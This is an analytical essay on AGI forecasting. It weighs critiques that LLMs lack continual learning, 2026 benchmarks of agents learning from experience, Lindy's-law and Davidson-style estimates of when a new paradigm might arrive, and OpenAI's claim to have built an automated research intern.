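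His description fits the first phase of LLM training better than the second. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model already learns from the results of its own attempts, which is fairly close to what he asks for. The main difference is that this learning stops before customers start using the model.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise much worse than people. On the same podcast in November 2025, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

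Patel considers continual learning the main obstacle. In June 2025 he compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and handing written instructions to the next student. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn an office job as easily as a person does. He also argued that if models generalised well, laboratories would not need to pay for separate practice in every kind of spreadsheet and web page.

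LeCun thinks developers should build on world models instead of text prediction. A world model is a system that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because most details are unpredictable, so his designs predict a summary of the scene that leaves those details out. In June 2025 Meta, where he then worked, trained such a system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In a new laboratory, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The small amount of robot data is impressive, but a million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

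Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic of short timelines, lists six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard says LLMs have made no progress on any of them. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates the data efficiency problem. It learned from 971,000 human games before it began to practise by itself. At ten minutes each, those games amount to 18.5 years of continuous play.

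The list is useful because it names the problems in advance, but the claim of no progress no longer holds up. Agents now finish some programming tasks that take people a week, which they could hardly do without breaking a plan into smaller parts. The 80 per cent time horizon has grown from minutes to hours, and Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player. None of these problems is solved, but that is a much weaker claim than saying there has been no progress.

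Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, made a case against LLMs reaching AGI in March 2025 that relied on fewer missing abilities. He expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that were reliable on fixed kinds of task but failed on others. He thought models would handle longer and longer tasks, but only at steeply rising cost, and without finding a compact method that worked at any length. Task lengths have kept growing since then, but so has spending on computing power, so the record fits his account as well as his opponents'. He guessed that only a few insights were missing and that finding them would take five to 15 years.

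These critics agree that something is missing, but their remedies conflict. An addition to present LLMs might be enough to solve Patel's problem, whereas LeCun would replace their basic design. Sutton distrusts learning from human text, while Ruthenis thinks it produces real but limited ability. Sutskever's diagnosis, that models generalise poorly, might explain several of the other problems, because a system that generalised well would need fewer examples and could learn a job from a month of experience.

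A forecast depends heavily on how many separate problems there are, because AGI can't arrive until the last one is solved. Solving all six of Bouchard's problems might take one discovery, six, or some number in between, and nobody knows which.

### Long contexts, notes and frequent retraining

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested making the context longer. Byrnes reports that Amodei thinks this might be enough by itself for the continual learning that models would need to form what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. That is enough for the documents of a fairly large project, but a year in a full-time job lasts about 2,000 hours. To do a whole job, an agent would have to keep notes and choose which to reread.

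For much office work, notes may be enough. A new employee mostly needs to learn where things are, who approves what, and which shortcuts cause trouble, and a model can use such facts as soon as it reads them. Byrnes objects that a database does not help someone who cannot understand it, such as a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database on lasers and asked to design a better sensor. But an LLM has already read a great deal about lasers, and few jobs require working in a field that does not yet exist.

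Frequent retraining could teach a model some of what notes cannot. If a company retrained its model every month on what its agents had learned, the agents would be at most a month behind. They would also have an advantage over people, because what one copy learned would reach every other copy. Patel has pointed out that this sharing could make AI improve very quickly once it can learn on the job.

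Retraining works best for lessons that many customers share. A single office may produce only a few examples of its own problems, and a model with poor data efficiency will learn little from them. Customers may also refuse to let a developer train on their records if competitors use the same model. The developer could train a separate small set of weights for each customer, but it would then have to prevent forgetting in thousands of versions.

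Defenders of the present approach can add that laboratories have had little reason to work on the problem while larger training runs kept improving their models. The ARC-AGI record gives this some support, since scores on the later versions rose within months of the leading laboratories becoming interested. But many good researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting since 1989, and progress has been slow. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* offers the more hopeful explanation that the field concentrated on the wrong problems, though it still judges people to be better continual learners than AI.

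### How well agents learned from experience in 2026

In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*, which scored models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 points and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The gated view predicts this pattern, in which the total rises while one ability does not improve. However, the paper scored the models themselves and treated long contexts as a way of compensating for the missing memory. The 2026 tests let agents use contexts, notes and other software, so they come closer to measuring what a customer would get.

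*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, for example. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and scores higher if it makes fewer, so learning the labels early saves queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

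To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues run the same system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. Their measure, the normalised gain, is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent.

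The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4 per cent. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent with the same setup, so the stronger model did not learn more from experience. Agents often held on to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong. On a series of medical studies they learned almost nothing, because they kept following accidental correlations.

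Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than software designed to manage memories. That holds for most of the systems they tested. One that updates a written playbook cost twice as much as the best-performing system and gained 8.6 per cent. But another, Mem0, gained 20.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, against 20.1 for the same model with its plain history. They tested no method that changes a model's weights, and they report no human scores alongside these results. Even an excellent learner would probably fall well short of 100 per cent, because it needs the early problems to find the pattern.

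Memory software also helped unevenly in other tests. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models. Every kind of memory did better than none for every model, but adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranged some tasks in sequences so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later. Memory designs differed clearly on these sequences but hardly at all on ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and new tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

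Outside a test, an agent would also have to work out which of its past experiences are relevant. *Routed Continual Learning (2026)* studies this by mixing several kinds of task without telling the system which tasks belong together.

The results most favourable to the models come from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), which introduced 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Agents played each game five or ten times and could carry over what they had learned. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

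| Player | Average best score | Average score | Improvement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students scored higher than any agent and explored more varied strategies. But the comparison favours the humans, because the researchers picked the best student separately for each game after seeing the scores. An agent that keeps up with the top three of about 25 students is learning well by ordinary standards. Opus 5's scores did not improve at all when it could keep nothing between rounds, so the experience clearly mattered.

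One agent combined two ingredients, failed, and wrote itself a rule against trying many other combinations, including one that would have worked. When the characters and layouts changed every round but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half, while Opus 5's fell by only about a seventh. Stronger models seem better at noting why an action worked, not just that it did.

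All of this learning happens within ten rounds of a small game, and the agent can keep most of the record in its context. Patel's objection is about months of work, and Byrnes's is about whole new fields. Researchers have started on longer tests. In *Continual Learning Exam (2026)*, agents doing simulated office work must pass each level to unlock the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch (2026)* examines whether research agents get better at experiments over a series of projects.

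### Does reinforcement learning transfer to new tasks?

Retraining is a good substitute for continual learning only if practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with a card game where the player must make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15 per cent, while training on worked examples lowered it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task, where the test replaced compass directions with left and right, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while training on worked examples lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

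So reinforcement learning did transfer, though the rule changes and the gain at cards were both small. Maggie Huan and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks in July 2025. They used different methods to train a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in other subjects, whereas training on worked solutions often made them worse.

Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models much that is new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals solved more problems when given many. The training had apparently made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach. An Nvidia team then trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some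 problems the original could not, however many attempts the original was given. These experiments used far less computing power than the leading laboratories now use, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

*Learn2Play Bench* contains an indirect test on recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 57.0 in OpenCode. Li and colleagues think models do better in the harness they trained with, and that companies also adapt their harnesses to their models. If the first explanation is right, the model loses much of its advantage after a change of tools that would hardly slow down an experienced programmer. This supports Sutskever's view of the models more than the claim that they cannot generalise at all, since Sol still learned the games in the unfamiliar harness.

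### Models that change their own weights

Google researchers are trying to remove the sharp division between temporary context and permanent weights. Their 2025 Nested Learning design, Hope, replaces the frozen layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand, and a third every ten million. The more often a block updates, the faster it adapts and the sooner it forgets, but the knowledge it loses can sometimes be recovered from a slower block. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in learning new languages and answering questions about new documents.

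Hope still forgets eventually, because new knowledge competes with old for the same parameters. The 2026 sleep method therefore adds a period in which the model takes in little or no new data. The method first activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, so the older parameters can stay unchanged. The model then "dreams", generating its own practice material and using reinforcement learning to improve on the recent additions. Behrouz and colleagues report that this helps with learning new facts, long contexts and sequences of tasks.

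These are real attempts at what Byrnes asks for, because the weights change while the system is in use. But the experiments use standard research tasks, which are very different from months of work in a job. A model that keeps activating new parameters keeps growing, so it may become more expensive to run as it learns. Continual learning would also create a safety problem, because after a month the model would differ from the one the company had tested.

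### An engineering problem or an open question?

For facts, preferences and procedures, continual learning looks like an engineering problem with partial solutions. Agents that keep notes do better than agents that don't, and the strongest can learn odd rules about as fast as good students. Agents still make mistakes such as drawing a general rule from one failure, but laboratories have often reduced faults of this kind by training. A planner could reasonably expect steady improvement. Learning of this kind may cover a large part of office work.

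How AI systems could build up a deep understanding of something new over months is still an open scientific question. The best evidence that they can do it by keeping notes comes from short games, and no method that changes a model's weights has yet been shown to do it in ordinary work. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, it includes research at the edge of a field and so needs this ability. The commenter who argued with Byrnes thinks automating AI research might need very little of it, because existing mathematics and computer science already provide much of what is needed. If that is right, the AI systems could then help find the rest.

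Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would do the most to settle the matter. A laboratory would train one model without linear algebra and another with it, give the first model textbooks and several weeks of computing time, and compare both with university students on problems not in the books. If the first model caught up using notes alone, frozen weights would not be a barrier, and longer contexts and better notes would probably be enough. If it caught up only after changing its weights, and kept its other skills, developers would have a working method to scale up. If it failed both ways, that would be the strongest evidence yet for a gate.

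The experiment would be expensive because the laboratory would have to remove linear algebra even from texts on physics, economics and computer graphics. A small model would cost much less, but its failure would prove little, because some methods, such as writing out intermediate steps, began to help only in very large models.

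## Estimating the wait for a new paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that a new paradigm as important as the transformer will arrive within three years.

### Lindy's law

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule for estimating how long something will continue from how long it has already continued. He explains it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a walker who knows nothing about geysers. If the walker reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it will almost certainly not erupt in the next hour, because that would mean the walker had arrived in the last hour of a 100,000-year gap. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely.

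The formula follows from one assumption, that the walker is equally likely to arrive at any point in the gap between two eruptions. Suppose t years have passed since the last one. The remaining wait is longer than s years only if those t years make up less than t/(t + s) of the whole gap. The fraction that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so

P(wait longer than s) = t/(t + s)

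Setting this to one half gives s = t, so the median wait equals the time already passed. Setting it to three quarters gives s = t/3, so there is a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be shorter than a third of that time.

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. His median wait for another discovery of that size is therefore nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for a comparable discovery and a 25 per cent chance that it comes within a little over five. He had already applied the rule to the growth of AI capabilities, which people usually date from 2019. Under that rule, the chance that a seven-year trend ends within another two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent.

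The same formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives for 27 years, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing does for 81. Alexander's calculation gives a new paradigm by 2029 the same probability, one in four, as none before 2053. That chance of an early arrival is enough for his argument against people who treat AGI as too distant to worry about, but it is not much help to someone who has to choose a date.

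The rule also assumes that people ask the question at a random moment. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that they don't, because interest in AI forecasts grows as AGI approaches. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, the typical person asks one doubling time before AGI arrives, so the remaining wait is shorter than Lindy's law suggests. But interest also surges right after a breakthrough, when nearly the whole wait for the next one may remain, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

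### Which discoveries count?

Alexander chooses a starting date by asking how much AGI will have in common with LLMs, as a biologist might ask when two species last shared an ancestor. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the LLM, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore bases his estimates on the transformer and deep learning, though the same formula works for the other landmarks on his list.

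| Discovery of comparable size | Years since then, in 2026 | 25 per cent chance within | 50 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The median ranges from two years to 59, and the formula doesn't determine which row to use. That choice depends on how different AGI will be from present systems, which the two sides disagree about.

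Alexander also drew up his list knowing which ideas had led to today's LLMs. It leaves out logic programming, which Japan's planners took for the next paradigm in 1982. The next paradigm may fail in the same way, or succeed at something other than what AI still needs to reach AGI. If it had only an even chance of supplying the missing ability, the chance of getting that ability within three years would be about half of Alexander's 25 per cent.

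Hindsight can also make the wait look too long. Few people in 2018 would have called the transformer the most important idea of the decade, and somebody may already have published the next one. If so, the remaining wait is the time it takes others to notice it and make it work.

### From discovery to working system

By Lindy's law, a discovery as important as the transformer has a 36 per cent chance of arriving within five years. But turning it into AGI could take years, as it took five years to get from the transformer paper to ChatGPT. If that step took three years, the discovery would have to arrive within the next two years for AGI to arrive within five, and the chance of that is 18 per cent.

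Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to invest in it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a brain-sized model. He is probably right about the hardware, but knowledge may transfer less well because engineers have spent years fitting their software, training data and chips to the transformer. Reasoning models spread quickly partly because they were LLMs with more training. A system that learned from video, or kept changing its own weights, might need new tools.

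He even suggests that a new paradigm may cause no noticeable delay. On his account, laboratories ignore alternatives while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would resume where it had left off.

His own example of the airspeed record suggests that this doesn't always happen. He describes how each type of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The sequence then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type. AI companies have plenty of reason to pay, but they may not notice when they need to. Under gated progress, scaling would keep raising most scores, so a laboratory would see no reason to look elsewhere and could be late to start a serious search for a replacement.

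### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the next paradigm may take more work than the last. The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites their estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress continued at roughly the same rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites their estimate that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, also took more and more researchers, and Genewein and colleagues think the same probably applies to AI research.

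Other economists dispute the finding. They argue, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that new technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient.

Alexander accepts that discoveries may get harder but replies that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

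A rough calculation supports him. To offset a halving of productivity every 13 years, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites a count in which the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4 per cent a year over two decades. If effort grew as fast as papers, and AI research became harder at the average rate, the flow of new ideas would still have increased by nearly 6 per cent a year. But papers are an imperfect measure of effort, and researchers who work on the same problems at the same time often duplicate one another's results.

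In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) focus on duplication. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and found that attention narrowed sharply from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. A standard measure of inequality, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. It had hardly moved before then, even during the deep learning boom that began in 2012. Of the 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields, 54 per cent were into AI.

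Lu and colleagues also counted new ideas, which they defined as nouns never before in regular use that appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. The share of new ideas jumped after the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The total number of ideas in use also fell at the end of each cycle, modestly the first time and severely the second. They conclude that a successful paradigm uses up the variety of ideas from which researchers would have built its successor.

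If Lu and colleagues are right, ten thousand extra researchers who all work on LLMs may do little to bring forward a replacement for LLMs, and Alexander's reply is much weaker. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a field refining a good method will coin fewer new words even if its research is going well. Reasoning models also arrived seven years into the narrowing, though they extended the dominant paradigm rather than replacing it. Lu and colleagues say that they have too few years of data since 2022 to make a definite claim about LLMs, and that nobody can yet identify the next breakthrough in advance. Their evidence is a reason to doubt that the search for alternatives will speed up as fast as the field grows, but it does not show that the search has slowed.

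### How the number of discoveries changes the odds

Growth in the field speeds up discovery and harder problems slow it down, so a constant rate is a reasonable middle assumption. This means a constant hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time given that it has not happened yet. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in AI in 14 years, or about one every five years. That rate is convenient for illustration, but three events are far too few to establish it.

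If breakthroughs arrive independently and the expected number in some period is m, the chance of exactly k is e^(−m)mᵏ/k!. Over five years m is 1, so the chance of no breakthrough is 37 per cent, the chance of exactly one is also 37 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent.

Lindy's law also extends to several discoveries if we assume that they arrive at a constant but unknown rate. The chance of at least k discoveries within s years is (s/(t + s))ᵏ. The last two columns of this table use t = 9, the transformer's age in years.

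| Discoveries needed | Within 5 years, at one in five years | Within 10 years, at one in five years | Within 5 years, by Lindy's law | Within 10 years, by Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63 per cent | 86 per cent | 36 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Two | 26 per cent | 59 per cent | 13 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Three | 8 per cent | 32 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |

Lindy's law gives lower odds because it allows for the possibility that discoveries of this size are rare. If they happened once every five years on average, a gap of nine years would occur only about 17 per cent of the time. The nine years since the transformer therefore suggest a slower rate, unless reasoning models count as a comparable discovery.

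Alexander's estimate assumes that one discovery is enough. If three are needed, the five-year odds at the constant rate fall from 63 per cent to 8 per cent. Halving the rate instead would lower them only to 39 per cent. Averaging the rows, which treats one, two and three discoveries as equally likely, gives about 32 per cent for five years and 59 per cent for ten.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI forecasting, suggested in a debate on AGI timelines that AGI needs several more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer and reasoning models. He thought such breakthroughs came only every few years. One critic replied with seven comparable ideas from the previous ten years, including scaling up text prediction. Newman declined to defend his numbers and hoped that someone would estimate more rigorously how many breakthroughs AGI needs and how many to expect each year.

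The rate of breakthroughs and the number still missing must count ideas of the same size. Including smaller ideas, as the critic's list does, raises the rate but also raises the number AGI needs. A forecaster who takes the rate from a list that includes smaller ideas and the number missing from a list that excludes them will get a date that is much too early. The rate must also include only breakthroughs that AGI needs. If only half of them qualify, the relevant rate is one in ten years, and the ten-year odds fall to the table's five-year odds.

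### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used similar mathematics to forecast AGI without asking which discoveries it needs. He defined AGI more strictly than most, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

He started with Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had occurred before the count began. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036. Lindy's law gives the same result, since 16/(64 + 16) is 20 per cent.

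Davidson considered this far too optimistic. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, though ambitious projects hardly ever succeed so fast. He therefore replaced it with a more general rule:

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here E(p) is the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds, 1/N is the estimate for the very first trial, and n is the number of failures since. v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example that starts from 1 in 100. A hundred failures lower the estimate to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1.

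He chose N by comparing AGI with other goals. Eleven ambitious aims that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, though this sample excludes aims that were never achieved. He also considered how often technology transforms society, and a study that put the chance of solving a notable mathematical conjecture in any given year at about 1 in 170. He settled on 1 in 300 for the first year of AI research, and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. After 64 years without success, the annual chance falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which implies a chance of about 4 per cent by 2036.

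Davidson counted trials in years, but also in 1 per cent increases in the total amount of AI research ever done or in the largest amount of compute used to train a system. Each doubling contains about 70 such increases, so fast growth produces many trials in a few years and raises the odds of success.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
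| A calendar year | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 9 per cent |
| A 1 per cent increase in total research | 2 per cent | 8 per cent | 15 per cent |
| A 1 per cent increase in the largest training compute | 2 per cent | 15 per cent | 22 per cent |

He combined these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

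One input to Davidson's forecast is now out of date. His cautious case assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. His other case assumed that spending would reach $100 billion, which raised one typical estimate from 7 per cent to 13. Davidson also deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI systems had come to AGI. This kept him from reading too much into the latest results, but it also means that the capabilities AI has gained since 2020 cannot change his figure.

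A reader of the same guide on LessWrong called the method useless, arguing that it makes no sense to pick out a clear-cut "first trial" at AGI or give it a probability. Nobody in 1956 did make a serious attempt that could have succeeded, and the result depends heavily on the probability chosen for that year. The method is more useful for showing how little seventy years of failure should count. Anyone who expected AGI to be hard from the start also expected those failures, so they are little reason for that person to become more pessimistic. Davidson concludes that an estimate well below 5 per cent for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

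### Does unpredictable mean far away?

Yarrow Bouchard, who listed six unsolved problems on the way to AGI, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1 per cent and thinks it might be below 0.01 per cent. Bouchard defines AGI more strictly than most, requiring it to match people in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and originality. The argument rests partly on the limits of scaling, such as the electricity and training data it would need. If this part is right, AGI depends on a new paradigm, and Bouchard says no one can know how long it will take to discover one.

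Not knowing how long something will take is a reason to spread the odds over short and long waits, and it cannot justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Lindy's law would give such a low chance of a new paradigm within seven years only if the field had already gone about 7,000 years without one. Bouchard also endorses the physicist David Deutsch's version of Popper's argument and calls guessing probabilities about the content of new science nearly pointless, but the 0.1 per cent figure is itself a very confident guess at a probability.

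Bouchard adds that even if somebody found the right paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to become AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, who also thinks LLMs will not become AGI, challenged this. He pointed out that in 2018 the LLM was an obscure idea from a paper or two, and that seven years later LLMs were solving Olympiad mathematics problems, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new paradigm could go from obscurity to AGI within seven years.

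Bouchard replied that the estimate was an intuition from watching the field. Deep learning took 42 years from the invention of its main training method in 1970 to its breakthrough in 2012, and LeCun expected his own research programme to need at least a decade. These are fair reasons to expect a long delay, but two slow examples cannot justify odds of a thousand to one. For most of those 42 years, researchers also lacked the computing power that laboratories now have.

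A better defence of Bouchard's figure is that AGI needs several independent discoveries. At one breakthrough every five years, the chance of six within Bouchard's seven years is 0.3 per cent. Lindy's law, which allows for uncertainty about the rate, gives about 1 per cent. A delay between discovery and use would reduce both figures. So a forecaster can get close to 0.1 per cent without assuming an absurdly slow pace of discovery.

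But this forecaster has to be almost certain how many breakthroughs are needed. At the same rate, the chance of at least one breakthrough in seven years is 75 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance that a single breakthrough would be enough, and that companies could quickly put it to use, adds 0.75 percentage points, more than seven times Bouchard's total. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, the chance of this has to be less than about 1 in 750. Critics of LLMs are far from agreeing that it is so small, since some of them think one weakness in generalisation may explain most of the models' other weaknesses.

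Researchers can also work on six problems at once. If the rate of one in five years applied to each problem separately, the chance of solving all six within seven years would be 18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if it applied to the whole field.

When Davidson modelled AGI as several independent parts, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2 per cent with one part to 5.4 per cent with two. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research the same, so needing more parts made early success less likely and later success more likely. He also did not assume how many parts researchers had already finished. The argument from several discoveries therefore requires knowing that several are still missing, as well as that AGI needs many.

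Research on Bouchard's six problems can provide evidence about how many discoveries are still missing. If one new method clearly improved data efficiency, continual learning and reliability together, the number would probably be small, and a forecast of a few years would be much easier to defend. If researchers solved continual learning but the other problems did not improve, forecasters should expect that several more discoveries are needed and plan for a longer wait.

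## OpenAI's dated targets for automated research

Every estimate of how long a new paradigm will take depends on an assumed pace of research. If AI systems took over much of the research, discoveries could come sooner than the past rate implies. OpenAI has set two dates for such systems, and the first has already passed.

### From intern to researcher

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave target dates for automated research. The Decoder reported that the first target was a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, which would speed up human research significantly. The second was a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. When asked about AGI, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). He preferred to build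 an automated researcher and define what that meant.

The first target, an automated research intern, replaced a goal that nobody could agree on with one that sounded easier to check. But interns vary widely, so the word alone set no standard. By March 2026 the target had become more precise. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days.

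On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) kept the task length of a few days and added that the tasks are "well-defined" and that the system works under human direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The objection is only partly fair, since the task length had been public for six months. But the definition includes no success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably satisfy it.

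It also leaves out the significant acceleration of research that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI says its data fit the impression among many of its staff that agents are speeding up their progress, but adds that the overall pace probably won't keep up with the individual measurements.

The target for 2028 may have become easier too. In September OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision, whereas The Decoder had earlier described a fully autonomous one. The Decoder's wording was a journalist's summary, so the goal may never have changed. But a system that completed long projects under supervision would meet only the September description, and OpenAI could avoid an argument in 2028 by saying now whether the target requires full autonomy.

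### What OpenAI measured

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure includes time agents spend on hopeless ideas.

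Other measurements reflect results more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Researchers asked for less technical help, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions because so few people came.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern covers longer tasks, which take a few days.

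OpenAI's later figures are better, with agents completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone by October. If METR's formula, which roughly fits those figures, also holds for longer work, agents would complete about 17 per cent of three-day tasks alone. This extrapolates far from two data points, but it suggests that the AI intern needs help with most of its longer assignments. Human interns often do too, so OpenAI's claim is defensible under the company's own modest definition.

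The first date was also close to what extrapolation would have given. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of about three hours in August 2025 and doubling every 131 days, the trend would have reached 24 hours, or three working days, in September 2026. OpenAI therefore met a deadline that required the trend to continue, which is a success for steady progress but not evidence that anyone can predict when a discovery will happen.

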